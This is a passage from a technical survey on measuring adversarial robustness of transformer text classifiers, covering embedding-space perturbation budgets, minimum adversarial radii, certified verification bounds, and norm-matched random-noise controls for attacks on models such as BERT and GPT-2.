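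They also tested this on 100 sentences from SST, the source of SST-2, where people rated single words and phrases from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The words with the smallest relative radius in each sentence were on average 0.57 points from neutral, compared with 0.01 for those with the largest, so a radius measured this way appears to track something about meaning.

Stating the budget as a share of the embedding norm can still mislead. If all the embeddings in a table contain the same large vector, that vector inflates every norm but doesn't help distinguish one word from another. A budget of 5% of the norm could then be large compared with the differences between words.

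### A share of the distance to the nearest other token

Distances between embeddings don't have this problem, because subtracting one embedding from another cancels any vector common to both. The table below uses the nearest-token distances that Zhang and colleagues measured across BERT-tiny's 30,522 tokens. Their larger budget was 0.002, and the last column includes a budget of 0.01 for comparison.

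| Nearest-token distance | L∞ | ε = 0.002 as a share | ε = 0.01 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the vocabulary | 0.030 | 6.7% | 33% |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 2.8% | 14% |
| Median | 0.106 | 1.9% | 9% |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 1.5% | 7% |

A budget of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance between the closest pair of tokens. Most tokens are about equally far from their nearest neighbour, so as the budget grows from 0.03 to 0.134, the share of tokens from which a perturbation can reach another token rises from zero to about 90% of the vocabulary.

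If a perturbation is smaller than half the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token's embedding, the perturbed vector is still closer to its own token than to any other. For BERT-tiny, this is true of every token at budgets under 0.015.

These shares are valid only if the ball and the distances are defined at the same point in the model, and they probably aren't. The distances are between token embeddings in the vocabulary, which the model looks up before layer normalization. Zhang and colleagues call the ball "post-embedding", and in their theorem they treat the attention scores in BERT-tiny's first layer as an exact quadratic function of the perturbation. That is consistent with a perturbation added after the normalization that follows lookup, but not with one added before it, because normalization divides by a standard deviation and the scores would no longer be a polynomial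 in the perturbation.

In DistilBERT, that normalization makes the vectors much larger. If it does the same in BERT-tiny, the distances between tokens also grow, and 0.002 is less than 7% of the distance for the closest swap. The ball would still contain no other token, but the percentages would be wrong. An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by measuring the distances after normalization, with each pair of tokens at the same position.

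The distances also have to come from the classifier under attack. BERT-tiny has its own learned table with 128 entries per token, so the 0.030 figure can't be used for DistilBERT. Calculating the distances takes little compute, since a vocabulary of this size has about 466 million pairs and the experimenter has to compare them only once.

Two tokens can be a small distance apart and still differ in meaning. The nearest token may be a fragment of a word or ungrammatical in context, while a good synonym may be much further away. An experimenter can use the calibration to check whether the ball contains another token, but not whether that token would be an acceptable replacement.

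### Sweeping the budget

An experimenter who is unsure which budget is right can test many, starting at an ε so small that the attack changes nothing and increasing it until accuracy reaches zero. Because the right scale is unknown, it makes sense to multiply the budget at each step. For example, fifteen budgets, each double the one before, run from 0.0001 to about 1.6.

Testing at a single budget can hide a difference between two parts of a model or make the difference seem to hold at every budget. Zhang and colleagues compared two attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel within a layer) in the first layer of GPT-2, a language model. For each of 60 prompts, they tested whether they could prove that the head's most-attended token stays the same under every allowed perturbation. At ε = 0.0005, they could prove it on all 60 prompts for one head and on only one prompt for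 the other. At 0.002 both heads failed the test, so an experiment at that budget alone would have shown no difference between them.

That experiment measured the stability of attention, but accuracy under attack can behave the same way. If two classifiers both have zero accuracy at ε = 0.05, we can't rank them by comparing them at that budget. One may also be more accurate at small budgets and the other at large ones, so neither is more robust overall.

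### The minimum adversarial radius

Each example also has its own threshold. The minimum adversarial radius is the smallest ε at which some perturbation changes the model's prediction for that input:

$$r(X) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(X+\delta) \text{ predicts another label}\}.$$

If an attacker always found a successful perturbation when one existed, accuracy under attack at budget ε would be the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and whose radius exceeds ε. A list of radii therefore gives the accuracy under attack at every budget and shows which examples are fragile.

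For a linear margin the radius has a formula. If the margin is $m$ and its gradient is $g$, then

$$r_\infty = \frac{m}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{m}{\|g\|_2}.$$

In the previous section's two-dimensional example, the margin is 0.50 and its gradient is (3, 4), so the radius is 0.50/7 ≈ 0.071 in L∞ and 0.50/5 = 0.10 in L2. For a 20-token text with a margin of 3.17 and an average absolute gradient of 0.01 per entry (also an illustrative figure), the L∞ radius would be 3.17/153.6 ≈ 0.021.

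A transformer's margin is not linear, so the experimenter has to search. Bisection does this by repeatedly halving an interval:

```
low ← 0, high ← 0.001
while the attack fails at budget high:
    low ← high, high ← 2 × high
repeat 10 times:
    mid ← (low + high) / 2
    if the attack at budget mid finds a δ that changes the label:
        high ← norm of δ
    else:
        low ← mid
return high
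```

Ten rounds shrink the interval to at most a thousandth of its starting width. In the two-dimensional example, an L2 search starting from the interval 0 to 0.11 fails at 0.055, 0.0825 and 0.0963, succeeds at 0.1031 and fails at 0.0997. The interval is then 0.0997 to 0.1031, which contains the true radius of 0.10. The attack's step size has to change with the budget.

Only the upper end of the interval is certain, because the search has found a successful perturbation of that size. The lower end is only a size at which the attack failed. Suppose the true radius is 0.004 and the attack fails to find a successful perturbation at 0.005. The search then raises its lower end to 0.005, tests only larger sizes, and returns a radius that is too high. Restarts make such misses less likely, and so does a second search that starts just below the first answer.

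Attacks can miss a successful perturbation even in very small problems. Zhang and colleagues built a test problem with eight input numbers, small enough to check exhaustively whether any perturbation could change where an attention head attends most. In one of 24 cases, random sampling combined with PGD missed a perturbation that the exhaustive check found.

### Lower bounds from verification

An attack bounds the radius from above. Formal verification bounds it from below, by computing a number that the margin cannot fall under anywhere in the allowed set. If that number is positive, no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Bisection with a verifier in place of the attack finds a certified radius, and the true radius lies between the two:

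$$r_{\text{certified}} \le r(X) \le r_{\text{attack}}.$$

Finding the exact lowest margin is NP-hard (no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time) even for a simple network whose only nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. Verifiers therefore compute a number somewhat below the true minimum.

Shi and colleagues built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers. For every number the model computes, the verifier finds a lower bound and an upper bound that are linear functions of the perturbed embeddings. Linear layers preserve these bounds exactly. For a curved function such as the exponential in the softmax, the verifier places one straight line above the curve and one below it over the range of possible inputs.

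Attention is harder because it multiplies queries by keys, and the perturbation changes both. If $x$ is at least $l_x$ and $y$ is at least $l_y$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$, and therefore

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y.$$

The right-hand side is linear, as the method requires. For $x$ between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 3 and 4, it equals $3x + y - 3$. This matches the true product of 3 at (1, 3), but at (2, 4) it gives 7 when the product is 8. Each such bound is a little loose, and the errors compound as the bounds pass through the layers.

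Shi and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch, with one to three layers, and removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization to make the bounds tighter. They considered BERT too hard to verify tightly. The figures below are averages over ten correctly classified examples, with one word's embedding perturbed. The "word" columns give the distance from the original word to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label when it replaces the original.

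| Data | Layers | L2, certified | L2, word | L∞, certified | L∞, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.006 | 0.187 |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.111 |
| SST | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.024 | 0.105 |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.014 | 0.101 |

On Yelp, the certified L2 radius is 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word for a one-layer model and 7% for a three-layer model. That distance is nearly the same for both models, which suggests that the extra layers loosened the certificate more than they weakened the model. A cruder method, which tracks only the smallest and largest values each number can take, certified a radius of 0.00031 with one layer and less than a billionth with three.

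Perturbing two words at once reduced the certified L2 radius to 47–60% of the radius for one word. The comparison is rough because the two-word test used shorter sentences.

The upper figures in this table come from real words, not PGD. The gap may therefore exist because the certificate is too conservative, or because continuous perturbations much closer to the original word than any label-changing word already flip the label. Running PGD on the same models could have distinguished these explanations.

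Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, made that comparison for image classifiers. PGD's upper bound on the L∞ radius was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound. The researchers used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bound that any method of this layer-by-layer type could reach, and it was only slightly better than the bound from a faster existing method. Refining the same approach was therefore unlikely to close the gap.

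### What newer certificates add

Zhang and colleagues replaced the linear bounds with a richer description that keeps the products in attention exact and requires attention weights to add up to 1. On SST-2, they certified the label of 95 out of 100 sentences for BERT-tiny at ε = 0.002, with every token perturbed at once. The 95% confidence interval is 88.7% to 98.4%.

BERT-tiny is a pretrained model, which Shi and colleagues did not attempt, but it is far smaller than DistilBERT. The certificate is also weaker than a full proof. To carry the bounds through several layers, the method replaces the model with a linear approximation, estimates its error by sampling, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5. Random sampling and PGD found no counterexample on BERT-tiny or GPT-2, but that doesn't confirm the guarantee.

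*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines why such bounds are loose. Earlier verifiers for attention don't guarantee how close their answer is to the true value, so a poor certificate may mean that the model is fragile or only that the method is weak. Ataei traces the difficulty to multiplying a changing query by the keys and proves that the softmax is not the obstacle. This multiplication makes the exact worst case NP-hard to compute with as few as two tokens when each entry may vary within its own interval, as it does under an L∞ budget.

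Part of the looseness again comes from the difference between norms. Under an L2 budget, an attacker who puts the whole perturbation into one entry cannot change the others. A verifier that bounds each entry separately does not account for this limit and allows all 768 entries to use nearly the whole budget at once. For the variance inside one of GPT-2's layer normalizations, this overestimates the quadratic part of the perturbation's effect by a factor of 767.

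Ataei's method bounds all the products in an attention head together, as one convex optimization problem over cones. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter. The distance the head's output can move falls only by about half, so the certificate becomes relatively more accurate as budgets get smaller. On GPT-2's heads, the method's bounds were always tighter than those of two established methods that use linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

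That improvement applies to one head at a time. The certificate bounds how much the head's output can change when the normalized vectors it reads are perturbed, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier's label stays the same. Certification is also slow, taking a median of 382 seconds for one head at the twelfth query position. These certificates don't narrow the range in which a classifier's minimum radius must lie until someone combines them across all its heads and layers.

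### A perturbation smaller than any word swap

Suppose an attack on BERT-tiny changes every entry of every token embedding by 0.02 at lookup and flips the label. This perturbation seems small because 0.02 is less than the L∞ distance between the two closest token embeddings, which is 0.030.

The comparison with token swaps changes in L2, where a perturbation of 0.02 in each of a token's 128 entries has a length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 0.23$. The L2 distance between the closest pair of embeddings could be from 0.030 to 0.34. If the differences between their entries are distributed like Gaussian noise, the largest difference is about 2.8 times the typical one, and the distance is about 0.12. By the same estimate, a median swap has a length of about 0.43. The perturbation of each token would then be longer than the shortest swap, but about half as long as the median one.

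The attack also moves every token. Over a 20-token text, the perturbation's total L2 norm is about 1.0, more than twice that of the median single-word swap. So a perturbation's largest entry can be smaller than that of every word swap while its total L2 norm is larger than that of a typical swap.

The distance to the nearest word of any kind is also a lenient standard, because most replacements don't change the label. Shi and colleagues report a stricter one, the distance to the nearest word that does change it, which averages 0.101 in L∞ for their three-layer SST model. If that word is 0.10 away and an attack on one word's embedding succeeds at 0.05, the attack has changed the label at half the distance that any replacement at that position would need. This gives "small" a definite meaning, and the attack shows a sensitivity that replacing the word could not reveal at that distance.

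An attack that perturbs every token should be compared with replacements of several words, but enumerating them quickly becomes impractical. With a vocabulary the size of BERT's, there are about 930 million possible pairs of replacements for just two chosen positions.

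## Random perturbations as a control

An attack that moves every embedding entry slightly might lower accuracy just because of the total amount of change. Experimenters can test this with a norm-matched random perturbation, which has a random direction but the same size as the adversarial one, measured in the same norm and applied at the same place in the model.

The argument has three premises:

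Premise 1: At budget ε, the attack lowers the classifier's accuracy a lot.

Premise 2: Random perturbations of the same size leave its accuracy almost unchanged.

Premise 3: The two kinds of perturbation differ only in direction.

Conclusion: The direction does the damage, and size alone would not have done it.

The size of a perturbation still matters, because the same perturbation shrunk to a hundredth of its length would usually not change the classifier's prediction. Premise 3 depends entirely on how the experimenter builds the control.

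Adversarial specificity, a working name and not a standard term, is the gap between the two accuracies:

$$S(\epsilon) = A_{\text{random}}(\epsilon) - A_{\text{attack}}(\epsilon).$$

Suppose a classifier is 91% accurate on clean text, 90% under random perturbation and 40% under attack. The attack lowers accuracy by 51 percentage points, of which random noise of the same size accounts for one. The remaining 50 points are the adversarial specificity.

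Specificity, the gap between accuracy under random perturbation and accuracy under attack, is hard to interpret unless the accuracy under random perturbation is also reported. At a very large budget, random noise reduces a two-class classifier to guessing, with about 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, while a good attack reduces accuracy to zero. Specificity is then still about 50 points, even though the noise has already destroyed the input.

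### The gap in a linear classifier

Even for a linear classifier, the worst perturbation changes the margin much more than a typical random perturbation of the same length. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the $D$ embedding entries that the attacker may change. Under an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation points directly against $g$ and lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. A random perturbation of the same length is $\epsilon u$, where $u$ is a random unit vector, and it changes the margin by $\epsilon\, g \cdot u$.

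This change averages zero, because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely. To find its typical size, rotate the axes until $g$ lies along the first one, so that $g \cdot u = \|g\|_2 u_1$. The squares of the $D$ entries of $u$ add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages $1/D$. The root-mean-square change in the margin is therefore

$$\frac{\epsilon\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

A text of 20 tokens with 768 entries each has $D = 15{,}360$, and $\sqrt{D} \approx 124$. Random noise typically shifts the margin about 1/124 as much as the attack does, and half the time the shift is in the harmless direction.

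In so many dimensions, $g \cdot u$ is very close to normally distributed, so we can calculate the chance that one random perturbation flips a given text. If the perturbation is as long as the text's minimum adversarial radius, the margin is 124 standard deviations from zero and the chance is effectively zero. The chance is below 1 in $10^{30}$ at 10 times the radius, 0.7% at 50 times, and 16% at 124 times.

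Under an L∞ budget, the attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, while moving every entry by $\epsilon$ with a random sign changes it by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If all the gradient's entries are equally large, the random change is again 1/124 of the attack's. In the earlier example, where FGSM lowered the margin by 1.5, random signs would typically change it by 0.012. If the gradient is zero outside one token's 768 entries and equally large within them, the ratio rises to 1/28, because moving the other tokens affects the margin in neither the attack nor the control.

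Random noise therefore leaves a linear classifier's accuracy almost unchanged at every budget where the attack succeeds. The classifier's adversarial specificity then nearly equals the attack's total damage, so it adds no new information about the model.

### Curved decision boundaries

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to curved boundaries and to noise that is only partly random.

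Let $r^*$ be the L2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Now choose an $m$-dimensional subspace at random, and let $r_S$ be the smallest perturbation within it that changes the label. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, the theorem gives

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r^* \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r^*$$

with probability above $1 - 2(L+1)q$. The experimenter chooses $q$, and the constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend only on $m$ and $q$. Purely random noise is the case $m = 1$, in which the perturbation can only slide back and forth along one random line.

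The theorem bounds $r_S$ only loosely for a 20-token text. With $q = 0.05$ and two classes, $r_S is between 38 and about 4,100 times $r^*$ with a probability above 70%. Some of this width is unavoidable, since a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary. For a linear classifier, the normal approximation is sharper. Half of all random lines reach the boundary within 184 times $r^*$, and 90% of all lines reach it between 63 and 2,000 times $r^*$.

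For subspaces of a few hundred dimensions, the constants are close to 1. An attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation of about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times $r^*$, compared with 124 times for purely random noise. A little optimization makes mostly random noise much more harmful, and a control that uses only random noise cannot detect this.

For curved boundaries the same scaling holds if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. They take the point where this ball is smallest, and the curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by its radius. Their theorem requires

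$$\kappa\, r^* \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

For a single random line, a 20-token text and $q = 0.05$, the condition requires the ball's radius to be at least 80 million times the distance to the boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a classifier can fail it and still follow the $\sqrt{d}$ rule. But we cannot assume that a transformer meets it.

The experiments in the 2016 paper compared $r_S$ with $\sqrt{d/m}\,r^*$ on four combinations of image network and dataset, using subspaces between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10. These results support the rule for partly random noise on image networks, but they didn't include single random lines or any text.

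Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, approached the same subject through probabilities. If a flat boundary lies at distance $r^*$ from an input in $n$ dimensions, a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $R \ge r^*$ crosses it with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{(r^*)^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

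With 15,360 dimensions, the bound is 2.3% for $R = 50r^*$ and about $10^{-34}$ for $R = 10r^*$. The researchers prove related results for boundaries that are warped planes. They call such a model probabilistically stable because random noise almost never changes its prediction, even though it is unstable against an attacker.

They also identify a case in which the difference between random and adversarial perturbations disappears. If typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, the chance that random noise flips them doesn't fall towards zero. They also caution that high dimension alone doesn't guarantee that random perturbations with a fixed L∞ norm are harmless, because their L2 norm grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

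The image experiments by Sutton and colleagues show how far the flat-boundary calculation can be trusted. For every image whose label a gradient attack could flip, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii up to ten times the size of the smallest successful attack they had found, and recorded whether any changed the label. The first row gives the median over several two-class problems made from CIFAR-10.

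| Test images | Attack succeeds | Some random draw succeeds, 2× size | 5× size | 10× size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The percentages for random draws are shares of the images that the attack had flipped. They are small, as the theory predicts, but a flat boundary would make them far smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so for a random perturbation ten times the attack's size, a flat boundary should be 5.5 standard deviations away. The best of 2,000 draws would then succeed on roughly 3 images in 100,000, compared with the observed 41%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack, which searched along a single direction, overestimated the smallest successful perturbation. Both are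 plausible, so theory can't predict the accuracy under random perturbation, and an experimenter has to measure it.

Curvature can also make noise harmful on average. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, random perturbations of length ε change the margin by an average of $\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2D)$ to second order. When this average is negative, a larger ε lowers the margin in most draws instead of raising and lowering it equally often.

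Almost any classifier with thousands of inputs should show a large adversarial specificity, so a large value is not evidence that a particular transformer is unusually weak. To show that, an experimenter needs to compare the transformer with another model or with the prediction for a linear classifier. One option is to divide the distance along random lines at which the label changes by the attack's radius. For a linear classifier and a 20-token text, the median of that ratio is about 184. A much larger median for a transformer would suggest that the attack finds narrow regions close to the input that a flat boundary wouldn't have.

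### Designing a fair control

Matching perturbations by size alone isn't enough to satisfy premise 3. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) perturbed hidden states in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a language model. They either rotated each vector in a random direction or rescaled it, using the same L2 norm for both changes. At a norm of 1, rotation raised the model's loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. But rescaling did more damage on a test of subject-verb agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 points at a norm of 5, compared with 1.6 points for rotation.

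Neither change was adversarial, so two perturbations of equal L2 size aren't necessarily equivalent. A control that happened to stretch vectors could look harmless for reasons unrelated to the attack. The control should sample from all the directions available to the attacker.

The random perturbation must also apply at the same point in the model and to the same tokens as the attack. If PGD perturbs the embeddings at lookup and leaves the classification, separator and padding tokens unchanged, the random perturbation must do the same. If the attack limits the perturbation to each token separately, the experimenter should rescale the noise separately for each token.

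For an L2 budget, one can draw each entry of the perturbation from a normal distribution and rescale the vector to length ε. Drawing uniformly from inside the ball gives nearly the same result, because in 15,360 dimensions almost all the ball's volume lies near its surface.

In an L∞ box, the perturbations with the largest L2 norm are the corners, where every entry is exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and signed PGD tends to end close to one. Noise with each entry drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has only about 58% of a corner's L2 norm, so it is too weak a control. Setting each entry to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability gives a random corner instead.

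There is a precedent in work on image classifiers. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measured how quickly a network's gradient changes using both the gradient direction and random corners of the L∞ ball, scaled to the same L∞ norm. Only the largest entry of a raw gradient reaches ε after this scaling, so the gradient can have a much smaller L2 norm than the corner.

PGD has a similar but milder problem, since some entries may finish inside the box. A stricter control uses the attack's final perturbation for each text, with the sign of each entry chosen at random. This keeps the absolute value of each entry, so every norm and each token's share of the change are the same as in the attack.

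One random draw of noise per text is too few. PGD counts as successful if any of its steps flips the label, so the experimenter should report two figures for the noise. The mean accuracy over all draws measures the effect of a typical perturbation of this size. The worst-case accuracy, the share of texts that the model classifies correctly under every draw, measures what an attacker could achieve by guessing.

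Mean accuracy and worst-case accuracy over random draws can differ widely. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of flipping the prediction for a text, mean accuracy hardly changes, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 draws flips it. Worst-case accuracy therefore can't be interpreted without the number of draws.

A fair control uses at least as many model evaluations as PGD. With 40 steps and 5 restarts, PGD computes 200 gradients per text, so the control needs at least 200 random draws, or about 600 counting a backward pass as two forward passes. Extra draws help very little against a linear classifier. In 15,360 dimensions, the best of 200 draws lowers the margin by about 2.7 standard deviations, which is 2% of the reduction the attack achieves. The best of a million draws achieves 4%.

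### How many examples the comparison needs

SST-2's development set, on which researchers usually report results, has 872 sentences. For an accuracy of 91%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{872}} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one percentage point, and a 95% confidence interval extends nearly two points in each direction. That is precise enough to show that an attack lowered accuracy to 60%. It is too coarse to show whether random noise lowered it from 91.5% to 91%.

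A paired comparison does better, because it uses the same sentences in both conditions and most sentences get the same result in both. Suppose random noise turns 6 correct answers into errors and 2 errors into correct answers. The net loss is 4 sentences, or 0.46 points. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts and $n$ is the number of sentences, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{8 - 16/872}}{872} \approx 0.0032.$$

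That is 0.32 points, compared with about 1.4 if the experimenter treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of sentences. Even so, if a changed answer were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur 29% of the time, so the result would be consistent with harmless noise.

More random draws make the mean for these 872 sentences more precise, but they add no new sentences. Treating 200 draws on each sentence as 174,400 independent examples therefore gives confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

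### Random noise in training

The oldest random controls for text come from training rather than attacks. To show that adversarial training does more than training on noisy examples, Miyato and colleagues repeated their LSTM's training with scaled Gaussian noise in place of the gradient perturbations. They reasoned that in high dimensions an average noise vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) later reported the same kind of comparison with its own implementation.

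Both also tested virtual adversarial training, which picks the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities. It needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled reviews. The table gives error rates on unperturbed IMDB reviews.

| Training method | Miyato and colleagues | *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* |
|---|---|---|
| No added perturbation | 7.39% | 7.05% |
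| Random, labelled reviews | 7.20% | 6.74% |
| Adversarial, labelled reviews | 6.21% | 6.12% |
| Random, labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% | 6.44% |
| Virtual adversarial, labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% | 5.69% |

On labelled reviews, random noise produced 16% of the improvement from adversarial perturbations in the first experiment and 33% in the second. With unlabelled reviews added, it produced 41% and 45%. The direction of the perturbation clearly matters, but noise contributes more than expected from its 1/√D effect on a margin.

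It is unclear whether the random noise and the adversarial perturbation were the same size. Miyato and colleagues limited the norm of the adversarial perturbation over the whole review, but they describe scaling the noise on each embedding, which would give the noise a larger total norm if both used the same ε. They also tuned ε on validation data for the adversarial methods.

They also found a difference in the learned embeddings. After training with random noise, "bad" was still among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", but after adversarial training it was 19th. They attribute this to adversarial training pushing the model to keep small changes from reversing a review's meaning.

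Results are less clear in *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018), where Gaussian noise changed scores by −0.1 to 0.3 points over six tasks, and a variant combining Gaussian and adversarial noise changed them by −0.2 to 1.0 points.

These experiments all measure accuracy on clean text after training, so they do not measure adversarial specificity. A perturbation could badly damage a trained model and still be useless for training.

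### Random and universal perturbations of BERT

The closest evidence for a fine-tuned transformer classifier comes from Gao and Oates's *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks and looked for one vector that would cause errors when added to the embedding of every token in every text. They optimized the vector by gradient steps on 90% of the training data, used the rest to decide when to stop, and tested it on the evaluation data. The budget was an L2 norm of 0.05 to 0.2 per token, chosen to be well below the average embedding norm.

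Two random controls use perturbations with the same norm as the attack's. The first adds the same random vector to every token, just as the attack adds the same optimized vector to every token. The second gives each token in the vocabulary its own random vector. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Specificity is the accuracy with the shared random vector minus the accuracy under attack.

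| Data | ε | Shared random vector | Separate random vectors | Universal attack | Adversarial specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (clean 92.9%) | 0.05 | 92.8% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 3.6 points |
| | 0.10 | 92.9% | 92.5% | 82.3% | 10.6 |
| | 0.15 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 70.4% | 22.6 |
| | 0.20 | 93.1% | 92.4% | 58.5% | 34.6 |
| QNLI (clean 91.8%) | 0.05 | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 0.1 |
| | 0.10 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 2.0 |
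| | 0.15 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 84.4% | 7.2 |
| | 0.20 | 91.5% | 91.7% | 49.9% | 41.6 |

The random controls barely change accuracy as ε rises. On SST-2, accuracy goes from 92.8% to 93.1% with the shared random vector and from 92.8% to 92.4% with separate vectors. The 0.4-point fall is a net change of three or four sentences out of 872, well within the sampling error. Under the attack, accuracy falls steeply over the same range.

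Gao and Oates also measured how much each perturbation rearranged the vocabulary by counting how many of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same. On SST-2 at ε = 0.2, tokens kept 72% of their neighbours under the separate random vectors and 84% under the universal attack. By this measure, the noise disturbed the embeddings' relations to one another more than the attack did, but the attack caused nearly all the errors. This is good evidence that the direction of a perturbation matters.

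The experiment is a limited test of PGD. The paper describes the shared control as a single random vector and doesn't report the mean or worst case over many draws. The expected gap between random and optimized perturbations is also smaller than for an unrestricted attack, because a shared vector has only 768 free entries. For a linear classifier, a random shared vector would have 1/28 of the effect of the best one.

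Using a universal vector also limits the attacker. If the vector pushes every text towards one label, the model still classifies texts with that label correctly, so accuracy on a balanced two-class set falls only to about 50%. BERT's 49.9% accuracy on QNLI fits that pattern. An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each text could reduce accuracy further.

Random noise can harm BERT, depending on the size of the noise and where it is added. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) used FGSM and PGD to alter the hidden state from which BERT predicts a missing word. It set ε to 0.1 because larger values damaged too many other predictions, and reported that even random perturbations of magnitude 0.3 did considerable damage. Here the random control helped rule out a budget, which is perhaps its most practical use.

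### Random tokens at the same positions

The same comparison is possible with real tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. These models predict the next token rather than classify text, so the outcome measure was negative log-likelihood, a loss that rises as predictions get worse. The attack was a version of HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. For each token the attack replaced, the control put a random token from the vocabulary at the same position.

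HotFlip did more damage than random token replacement for all six models, whether up to 5% or up to 30% of the tokens could be replaced. The smallest GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.92 on clean text. At the 5% limit, random tokens raised it to 4.81 and HotFlip raised it to 5.38. At the 30% limit, they raised it to 8.52 and 11.03. Random replacement therefore produced 61% of HotFlip's increase in loss at the lower limit and 65% at the higher one, whereas random vectors barely changed BERT's accuracy. These results use different measures, but the perturbations also differ in size. A random token puts an unrelated word into the sentence, which is not a small perturbation.

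The control also drew only one token at each position, while HotFlip could test 50 candidates on the model and keep the most damaging one. Chan and colleagues varied the number of candidates on the smallest GPT-2 model at 30%. With one candidate, chosen by the gradient, the loss was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65.

So most of the attack's advantage may come from testing many replacements and keeping the best, and less from the gradient. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack rejects replacements that don't raise the loss, so it probably makes fewer edits when it has only one candidate. A control that tested 50 random tokens per position and kept the one with the highest loss would separate the two effects.

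### The missing PGD comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares per-example PGD with norm-matched random noise on a fine-tuned transformer classifier. Among the closest papers, *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) compares its attack with BERT-Attack, an earlier word-replacement method, rather than with random noise. *Evasion Attacks* ran PGD only on its image classifier, not on its DistilBERT spam filter.

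The results of Gao and Oates still limit what such a test could find. An attacker who may perturb each text separately, within the same L2 limit per token, can always use the universal vector. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 against the worst perturbation at ε = 0.2 therefore cannot exceed 58.5%, while the random vectors of that size left it above 92%. A random corner with an L∞ norm of 0.0072 has the same L2 norm per token, so it would probably lower accuracy just as little. No one has measured how much further PGD would lower the accuracy, or how the worst of several hundred random draws would compare.

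## From perturbed embeddings to text a person could type

PGD on embeddings produces perturbed vectors, which an attacker who can only type has to turn back into tokens. The obvious method is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, but when the perturbation budget is small, this usually restores the original text.

Let $a$ be the embedding of the original token and $b$ that of some other token. The perturbed vector $a+\delta$ is closer to $b$ than to $a$ exactly when

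$$\|\delta\|_2 \cos\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}\|b-a\|_2,$$

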